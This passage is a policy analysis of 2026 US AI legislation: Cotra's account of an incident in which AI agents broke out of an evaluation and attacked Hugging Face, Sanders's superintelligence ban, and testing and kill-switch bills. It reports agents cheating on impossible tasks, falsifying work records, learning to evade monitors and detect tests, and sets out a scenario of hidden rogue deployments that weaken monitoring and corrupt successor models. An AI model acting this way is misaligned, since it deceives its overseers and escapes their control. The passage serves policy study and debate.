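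The hardest question is when the company should need approval. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would have missed them. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill dated 4 December 2026 from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. "Use" could include work inside the company, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so the regulator would also need rules for testing to prevent a repeat, much as the FDA controls the first human trials.

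Another option is to intervene before training. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute with Tegmark, proposed legal limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He wanted to stop companies from building AI that could replace people. Compliance with such limits is easier to check than a claim about safety, but computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

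The comparison to medicine also has a technical problem, because an AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Cotra described a related problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When a company finds a model behaving badly, it may shelve the model and try a slightly different training method. The new model may have the same fault but not show it. A regulator that rejected models and invited companies to try again could cause the same cycle. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought that an ordinary government inspection would be useless and that crude rules might encourage companies to cover up problems.

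The best response is probably to inspect how a company trained its model as well as how the model behaves. That would make the agency's job much harder, because it would need staff who understand the training methods. Cotra noted that government AI institutes have talented people but can't pay them much.

### Cotra on training, and what comes after the incident

LaCasse called Cotra an "independent researcher". Cotra was independent of OpenAI, but she works for METR. That affiliation matters because she wants outside groups to do more to check AI companies, and METR is one of the main groups that would do it. She previously led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

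Cotra argues that if a reinforcement learning task is impossible, or its automatic check is carelessly written, a successful cheat earns more reward than an honest failure, so training strengthens the cheating. The obvious fix, using a monitor to find and discard attempts that involve cheating, can make the problem worse.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks and cheats in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90, and the company deletes those. The ten that the monitor misses still earn a full reward. After many rounds, the model may cheat more often in ways the monitor can't detect, even as the company records less cheating.

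Cotra would remove the faulty tasks from training instead of penalising the cheats one at a time. She would also keep the tools that monitor a model separate from those that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to fool the monitoring tools. She calls these ideas hypotheses and a minimum standard, and does not think they would be enough.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), Prakash Narayanan raised a simpler possibility, that the agents were not very clever and just worked down a list of options until they reached "cheat". Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, replied that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 incidents across 122 evaluations. That suggests the behaviour isn't a one-off, but it doesn't show what causes it. Cotra had more relevant evidence from OpenAI, which had reported that an agent with an impossible biology task also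 broke out and cheated. This makes the impossible tasks a more likely cause than ExploitGym's hacking theme. She could not test this by rerunning the incident with different tasks because the model had been retired.

Cotra's own conclusions go further than METR's report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover, which was a comparison with earlier cheating rather than a probability. The cheating that researchers had documented six months before the incident usually involved one agent altering a test or finding an answer file. She meant that another jump of the same size could give agents a strong motive to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running secretly on a company's computers without authorisation.

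She expects frontier agents to be capable of this by the end of February 2027, about six months after her essay. The takeover would come later. The hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they appeared, perhaps by tampering with their training data. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on the results. By the time anyone noticed, the agents might control the company and the systems a government would need to stop them.

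OpenAI caught its agents in July partly because they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra says the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" because she doubts that this will last. The agents tried to fool an automatic check because the published ExploitGym paper described one. She thinks they might well have tried to fool humans if the paper had described human reviewers.

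### What happens if AI takes over AI research

The speed of Cotra's scenario depends on how much AI research the companies automate. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defined full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She told 80,000 Hours that after this point, progress she would otherwise expect to take ten years or more might take one or two years, or even six months.

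Cotra's plan for that period is to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. A company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so the companies would have to coordinate. They would also need to know that the period had started. Cotra wants them to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product, and to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. She would rather make this information public than give it only to a government office, because she thinks a small staff would struggle to interpret it quickly and persuade anyone to act.

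Other researchers are less sure that automation would have such large effects. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned that most data comes from capability tests, which may not reflect real research. They also said it was unclear whether automation would speed up AI capabilities more than safety work. If safety work sped up just as much, Cotra's scenario would be less frightening. Cotra agrees that the data is poor. In the February interview, she cited a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed software developers down, though she did not expect that result to last.

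The journalist Timothy B. Lee has a different objection. An AI that killed everyone would have to run its own power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he argued that AI might never be able to sustain itself this way. The two discussed the shortcomings of humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, had earlier considered such self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years.

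Lee's point is a good reason to doubt that clever software could quickly cause extinction. It is a weaker argument against a takeover, since people in Cotra's scenario keep supplying the electricity and chips because they don't know what has happened or can no longer refuse.

### Where the three disagree

| | Probability | Timing | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% to 20% for extinction | In 2025, five to 20 years to human-level AI; in September 2026, perhaps one year left to set limits | Regulation now, and AI that cares about people |
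| Tegmark | "A lot higher than 20%" for the collapse of civilisation without regulation | Depends on whether companies keep racing | Approval before release; no superintelligence until developers can show control |
| Cotra | Gives odds for nearer events | Secret deployments possible by February 2027; AI that beats top experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s | Better training, outside audits and public reporting |

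The disagreement over remedies matters most for Congress. Tegmark would make companies wait until they had proved their systems were safe. Cotra would begin with voluntary assessments, partly to find out when current safety methods stop working. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that society could then decide whether it needed a pause. She is therefore less committed to a pause than the guest list might suggest. Her approach is easier to start, but companies can refuse to take part, and she says the warning signs may be much harder to see next time.

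Cotra also worries about badly chosen rules. After the incident, some people wanted companies to stop testing their models' hacking abilities, which she thinks would hide the danger without reducing it. She was equally critical of people in Washington who suggested punishing the models, since penalties for failing impossible tasks had helped cause the incident.

### What a probability of extinction can tell a legislator

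Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. A weather forecaster can check a 20% chance of rain against thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting such an event. The estimates therefore rest only on personal judgement, and stating it as a number can make it look more exact than it is.

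Estimates of the risk also vary widely depending on whom a senator asks. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record on ordinary predictions, put it at 0.38%. Hinton's range is 26 to 53 times the superforecasters' figure. Both groups made their estimates before the release of today's agents, so the numbers are old.

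The estimates still have some use. They show that several people who know the technology well do not regard the danger as negligible, and even the low figure is high for an outcome this bad. If the risk is 0.38%, a safety law that cut it by a tenth would lower it by 0.038 percentage points, saving about 130,000 lives on average in a country of 340 million people. A senator could think such a law worth passing without accepting Hinton's number.

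The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that a policy would reduce the risk by a tenth. Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate doesn't cover how much, if at all, an approval agency, a pause or better training would reduce the risk. A senator choosing between bills needs to know that more than the overall risk, and no expert has a reliable way to estimate it.

Forecasts about nearer events are more helpful because people can check them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Kokotajlo told the Senate about 50%. People can check both forecasts within a few years if they agree on a definition. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that asking people for such predictions and checking them over time might be the most flexible tool available.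 Her own six-month forecast is harder to check. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by the end of February 2027, agents may have been unable to set one up, or they may have done so undetected.

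## Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and pause development

Sanders wants Congress to act without waiting for a better estimate of the risk. The bill he wrote with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

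### From jobs to human survival

Sanders first treated AI mainly as an economic issue. When he appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025, much of the warning was about unemployment. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that the world was at the start of the most profound technological revolution in its history (Congressional Record, 2026). Gairola (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* that he discussed mass unemployment and inequality but also existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Sanders thought Congress was "way, way behind" in understanding the technology's impact.

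In March, Sanders tried to slow AI by stopping the construction of data centres, which house the chips that companies use to train and run it. He announced the plan with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and introduced his bill on 25 March. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That law would have to include federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval of new sites, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

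That bill's findings already cited the 2023 open letter and the petition against superintelligence that Hinton signed, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, also includes remarks by AI executives who had spoken in favour of slowing down. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, a condition that Sanders's bills leave out.

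In June Sanders returned to the issue of wealth with a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. An Associated Press story, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), mentions the fund alongside the ban. Sanders kept his older concerns when he took up the fear of extinction. But the September bill is the first of the three that would restrict AI models directly, and its pause does not depend on new protections for workers.

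### The August letter and the case for a law

On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause development voluntarily. He based his request on their companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce. The same year, OpenAI promised to halt development at a "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards.

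"That moment is here," Sanders wrote. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and news that week of the first new viruses created with AI, which he feared could lead to bioweapons. He also noted that scientists at the three companies had called for an international "pause button" that would give them a way to stop, but he wanted the companies to stop at once. He wrote that if they refused, he and his Senate colleagues would act. He announced the bill 24 days later.

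The promises he quoted let the companies judge when they have reached the threshold. None of the incidents in the letter proves that a company's own assessment would have been "critical", so Sanders did not show that any company had clearly broken its promise. But letting companies judge for themselves is also his best argument for a law, because a company under pressure from competitors has good reason to decide that it hasn't reached the threshold. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

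On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders's office claimed that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour these promises. This was an overstatement, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training by then, although both had chosen how much to stop and when to start again.

Sanders also argues that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future when they admit that they don't fully understand what they are building. He compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, when "you hit the brakes." He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and that it also threatened democratic institutions and the financial system.

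This second argument would hold even if Hinton's estimate of the risk were much too high. Someone can think extinction is unlikely and still want elected officials to decide whether anyone may build a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

### The bill's name and dates

The bill's official name is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, although the announcement from Sanders's office also calls it the "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act" once. Reports give two dates for its introduction. On 3 September, Sanders announced the bill but did not introduce it. His office called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) incorrectly stated that he had introduced it that day.

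Sanders and Casar unveiled the text and introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September. It later became S. 5493 in the Senate.

The briefing on 16 September therefore took place after Sanders announced the proposal but before he introduced the bill. Senators who attended could have read a one-page summary of the ban but probably not the bill itself. The Associated Press reported on the 23rd that Sanders had hosted colleagues for a briefing with experts the week before, but did not link the briefing to the bill.

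### What the bill would ban

The definition of superintelligence appears to have changed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described the introduced text as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

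The second definition is stricter, because an AI as good as a typical office worker at many kinds of work would meet only the first. As reported, neither definition specifies which humans the AI must outperform. A system could outperform the average person at law, medicine and programming but do worse than specialists in all three.

The bill's second definition covers any system, whatever its other abilities, that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani (2026) argued in a personal blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that this could include a narrow model that designs a pathogen. That seems wrong if "carry out" has its ordinary meaning, since designing a pathogen is only one part of an attack.

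A separate clause deals with such tools, and it is probably the most far-reaching in the bill. It concerns a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the text defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The ban applies to use inside a company as well as to products on sale. News reports describe five of the six:

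- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be resisting a shutdown, which Sanders's office gave as an example of a forbidden ability on 3 September.

The self-modification clause is a prohibition in the text that Reason quoted, and Casar presented it to reporters as a ban. Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which makes the clause sound like a monitoring rule.

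### What the pause would stop and when it would end

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained using 10^25 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). It would begin as soon as the bill became law.

A good AI chip that is a few years old can realistically perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of these chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A hundred thousand would take less than three days. Any large AI company could easily reach the threshold, but it is far beyond a university laboratory or a start-up that trains a small model for one purpose.

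Under the introduced bill, the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The objection that the pause has no fixed end is strongest here, because government departments nearly always have vacancies, and a literal reading of "fully staffed" could keep the pause going for years. A president who disliked the department could also prolong the pause by leaving its top jobs empty, or the Senate could do so by refusing to confirm anyone. Companies would have to wait even if they had met all the law's requirements.

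The risk that the pause could end too early gets less attention. It would end once rules exist, even if no one had solved the control problem. An administration that wanted AI development to resume could hire quickly and write weak rules. The petition Hinton signed was much stricter on this point because it made scientific agreement on safety a condition for lifting the prohibition.

A deadline would deal with the first problem but make the second worse, because opponents could delay the rules until the pause ran out. A better amendment might name the offices that must be filled and the tests that must be ready, so that neither side could argue about what "fully staffed" means.

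### The new department and the penalties

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level agency. Companies would have to submit plans to it before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would also need a charter, which is a federal licence to do so.

According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors want export controls to support that aim.

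The department could step in earlier than Tegmark's "FDA for AI". The requirement to submit plans before development would have covered even the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack, as would the ban on using such a system internally.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explained as a court order dissolving the business. He contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, whose largest fines are 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A rich company can pay a fine and keep operating, so the American bill would be a much stronger deterrent.

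Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A person is usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it without good reason. The standard matters because developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. An engineer whose model unexpectedly learned to deceive people would have a defence, but one who had seen the warning signs and continued might not. The OpenAI staff who investigated the alert on 27 June and let the run continue would be hard to classify, because they knew about the activity but misjudged it. That looks more like carelessness than recklessness.

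### What would happen to a current model

OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches human reasoning across most subjects.

OpenAI could not train a model like Astra during the pause. A frontier model released in September 2026 almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train, because a large company can reach that number quickly. After the pause, OpenAI would need a charter and would have to submit a plan before starting to train such a model.

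Whether OpenAI could keep Astra in use is less clear. The pause alone would stop development but leave existing products on sale. The definition of superintelligence might also spare them. Brockman's description of Astra fits the "match or exceed" wording of 3 September, which would have put the model at serious risk of a permanent ban. Under the wording in the introduced bill, OpenAI could argue that Astra matches human performance but does not exceed it. Ganglani, more confident, wrote in October that no model came close to general superhuman performance. That claim was too strong, given that OpenAI's president had talked about AGI less than six weeks earlier.

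Astra would probably fail the precursor clause. In the press release for the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the forbidden list. If the sponsors are right about current models, OpenAI could not deploy Astra, use it internally or possess it.

OpenAI's best defence would be to argue that "automate" means doing all AI research without people, which Redwood Research and Kokotajlo both treat as still in the future. But the clause also covers AI that "greatly" accelerates research. Reason cited a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the increase. If so, AI had raised the rate of improvement by more than half, and a court could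 reasonably rule either way on whether that counts as "greatly".

OpenAI could try to remove the forbidden abilities under the department's supervision. It might train the model to refuse hacking requests, though the model might still be able to hack. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Those skills are also much of what customers pay for, so it's hard to see how OpenAI could remove the model's ability to do AI research without removing them too.

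Improving Astra would also be illegal during the pause if "development" includes further training. That would stop OpenAI from making it more capable, as the sponsors intend. It could also delay fixes for bad behaviour, which companies often make by training a model further. After the pause, the department could approve further training, but an improved Astra would still have to pass the precursor test.

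The precursor clause goes further than a pause because it would require companies to withdraw some of what they already sell. That is also well beyond what Sanders asked for in August. The sponsors may want this, but they have not presented the bill to the public that way. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

### Vague definitions, enforcement and lost benefits

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Sanders would probably accept that description. Governments already ban people from keeping certain weapons and pathogens before anyone is hurt, and the fear is that a first disaster with superintelligence would leave no second chance.

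The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Almost any improvement in an AI's reasoning "could lead to" superintelligence, so the bill must rely mostly on its list of six traits to separate legal systems from illegal ones. Some of the traits are very broad. Language models already deceive people in ordinary tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their work. The bill also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, but only once and without defining it, according to Reason.

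In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He thought it might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which lacks the definition that the narrower bill would also need.

The pause would be the easiest part to enforce. Training runs above the threshold need many expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would know where to look. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing power, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model now may miss some in a few years. The precursor ban avoids this problem because it applies to models' abilities.

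Abilities are harder to check, though, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The threat of prison could also make staff less willing to look for forbidden abilities, since recording one would create evidence against their company. The department could reduce this risk by protecting people who report promptly and by running its own tests. If a publicly available model had a forbidden ability, a ban on possession could criminalize people across the country who have downloaded it, although the penalties for recklessness should not apply to those who had no idea what the model could do.

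How much benefit would be lost depends heavily on which clause applies. Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and the pause would still allow some of them. A small model that reads scans could continue as before because its training falls far below 10^25 operations. The loss from the pause would be whatever larger models might have achieved during the delay, which nobody can calculate in advance.

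The precursor clause could affect medicine more directly. A biology model that helps scientists design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus, and the bill forbids systems that make biological weapons easier to design. Researchers could lose a useful tool even if it is small and narrow and has no prospect of taking over. An exception for licensed laboratories would solve much of this problem, and nuclear regulators already treat dangerous materials that way.

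### Doubts among AI safety advocates

Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but did not endorse the ban. His group preferred "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

The populist language around the bill is one reason for a safety advocate to keep some distance from it. Sanders's office introduced the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". That may win over voters who already distrust billionaires, but it ties the problem of controlling AI to a fight over wealth in which most Republicans in Congress oppose him. If they come to see AI safety as a progressive cause, more modest safety bills could lose votes too.

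Ganglani expected the opposite effect. He thought the bill almost certainly wouldn't pass as written, but that such an extreme proposal would make milder rules look like a sensible compromise. Both effects are plausible. Steve Bannon's support for guardrails suggests that attacking technology companies doesn't put off everyone on the right, while Casar's interest in a skinny bill suggests that he thinks the full version is too much for most Republicans.

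The populist argument also fits poorly with the safety argument. Hinton and Tegmark fear that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, which would still be true if the public owned it. Sanders's other AI proposals mostly concern who gets the money. If his wealth fund held shares in AI companies, the government would profit from the growth that the ban is meant to limit. The ban itself avoids this problem because it would apply to every developer, rich or poor.

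Axios noted that some people criticize from the other direction, regarding talk of an AI apocalypse as another kind of hype for the industry. They would rather politicians dealt with AI's current effects on people. Sanders has spent much of the past year on those effects, so this criticism applies less to him than to most. But a bill whose pause depends only on safety rules would not directly help workers who lose their jobs to models already on sale.

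Some people building AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. According to Cappelletti, Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill's ban has no time limit, so even if researchers learned how to control superintelligence, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could build it.

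## Proposals to test and license AI without a general pause

Many lawmakers who wanted new AI rules in September 2026 thought companies should keep building and releasing models while outsiders checked them for serious dangers. Four such proposals had sponsors from both parties. They differ mainly in who does the checking and what happens after a bad result.

The strictest version of this position, such as Tegmark's "FDA for AI", would require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Judging by what is public, none of the four goes that far. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closer with a plan to certify new models and create a new federal agency (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but he proposed it in a post on X rather than in a bill.

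### The Hawley and Blumenthal testing program

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. It would cover developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill.

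Testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, deception of the model's operators, use by a foreign adversary as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or labour markets. The definition of loss of control is so broad that a coding assistant would probably meet it by editing a file it hadn't been asked to touch. This matters less than the vague wording in Sanders's bill, because this definition only guides testing and carries no penalty.

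A company training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 87 days. The bill would apply from the start, because its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The company would have to join the program, and the secretary of energy could demand the model's code, training data and weights, but training could continue throughout. A lawyer might argue that the model itself doesn't count until it passes 10^26 operations, around day 29.

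The bill restricts only release outside the company, so the company's staff can use a finished model immediately, even to help build the next one.

Government testers then attack the model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated criminal or hostile state and look for signs that it would deceive people or resist a shutdown. The department sends the company a formal report on the risks it found and on safety measures.

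A company could still release a model after an alarming report. The bill blocks release only if the developer refuses to take part or withholds material the secretary has asked for, in which case it would also pay at least $1 million a day. It is unclear whether a company must wait for the report, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define "participate". The department could argue that releasing a model halfway through testing means the company has stopped participating, but a court might disagree.

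The results would also help Congress write a stricter law. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. The program would develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

S. 2938 is therefore mostly a way to gather evidence. That was a sensible first step in 2025, but it looks slow after a summer in which AI agents broke into another company. The sponsors drew a different lesson from the incidents and argued in a letter requesting a vote from congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill has no clause overriding state laws.

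Lawmakers have also considered agencies other than the Department of Energy for the job. A bill by Mark Warner would require a review by the National Security Agency and penalize companies that refused, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking of advanced AI to private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

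The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes more duties on richer companies. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under its safety framework. It must also notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, such as a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights.

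A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The government licenses these verifiers but not the models.

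The verifier reports at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't get a bad finding softened before officials see it. The company has 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The reviews also cover models that the company uses only internally, so they would apply to a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents.

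Verifiers would apply a cost-benefit test, which a company passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, weighted by probability. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $2 billion could pass. This test is reasonable for cyberattacks but works badly for human extinction, because estimates of that probability are so unreliable.

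The bill requires less of companies after a bad review than its supporters hoped. In June, an aide to Trahan said the introduced version would make companies do exactly what verifiers considered necessary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The July text does not plainly require this. The company must describe its plans, and the Commerce Department must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap.

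The government would have much stronger powers in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring ten years in prison. This bill is the only one of the three with public texts that would let officials stop a training run.

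The 72-hour rule would have made little difference to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed a day after tracing it to its own agents. It might have mattered more in the German wiki case, where OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. That delay would have broken the rule if the activity counted as "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. Even then, OpenAI's report to the government would have been confidential.

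The audits and verifiers would apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a company that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt, however powerful its model. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if smaller models became dangerous.

The most disputed part of the bill concerns state laws on AI development, which the June draft would have overridden for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding them a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Transformer warned that the draft might also override some child-safety laws.

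The introduced version exempts laws that protect minors and limits the override to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. But the override no longer expires. States could not write tougher rules, though their attorneys general could sue companies under the federal ones. The clause forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new", so its effect on laws already in force, such as Illinois's recent audit law, is unclear.

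According to Transformer, the policy analyst Anton Leicht defended the June draft as a worthwhile trade because it would start building the federal capacity to govern AI. That argument is weaker for an override with no end date, since states would have no way to respond if the federal system turned out badly.

### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the government to be able to order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Lieu has argued that Washington lacks a proper way to do this. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline. In his view, officials had to improvise with a trade rule and choose between doing nothing and shutting the models down completely. The FRONTIER Act responds to the same problem by making its own emergency orders the only legal way,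 even for the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It applies only if the computing power used to develop the model was worth more than $100 million. The bill would require these companies to be able to cut off users, stop the model running and shut it down, but it would not require a safety test before release.

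Under the bill, a company must report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. Learning of an incident triggers the report, although Faegre Drinker's summary gives the trigger as use of the shutdown capability.

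Under Reps. Lieu and Moran's bill, the secretary of homeland security decides whether an incident has occurred and can then order anything from suspending one user to a full shutdown. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can go to court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost the company $20 million a day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the power applies to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, since the secretary must first find that an incident has already happened. The only state laws it overrides are open-records laws that might expose what companies tell the department.

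The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking an evaluation. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents reached the internet. Faegre Drinker presents the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models, but the drafters probably weren't thinking of this case, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

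OpenAI's main problem in July was noticing what its agents were doing, which a kill switch would not have solved. The bill also does little about models that anyone can download, because no company can switch off copies running on other people's computers.

### The draft from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

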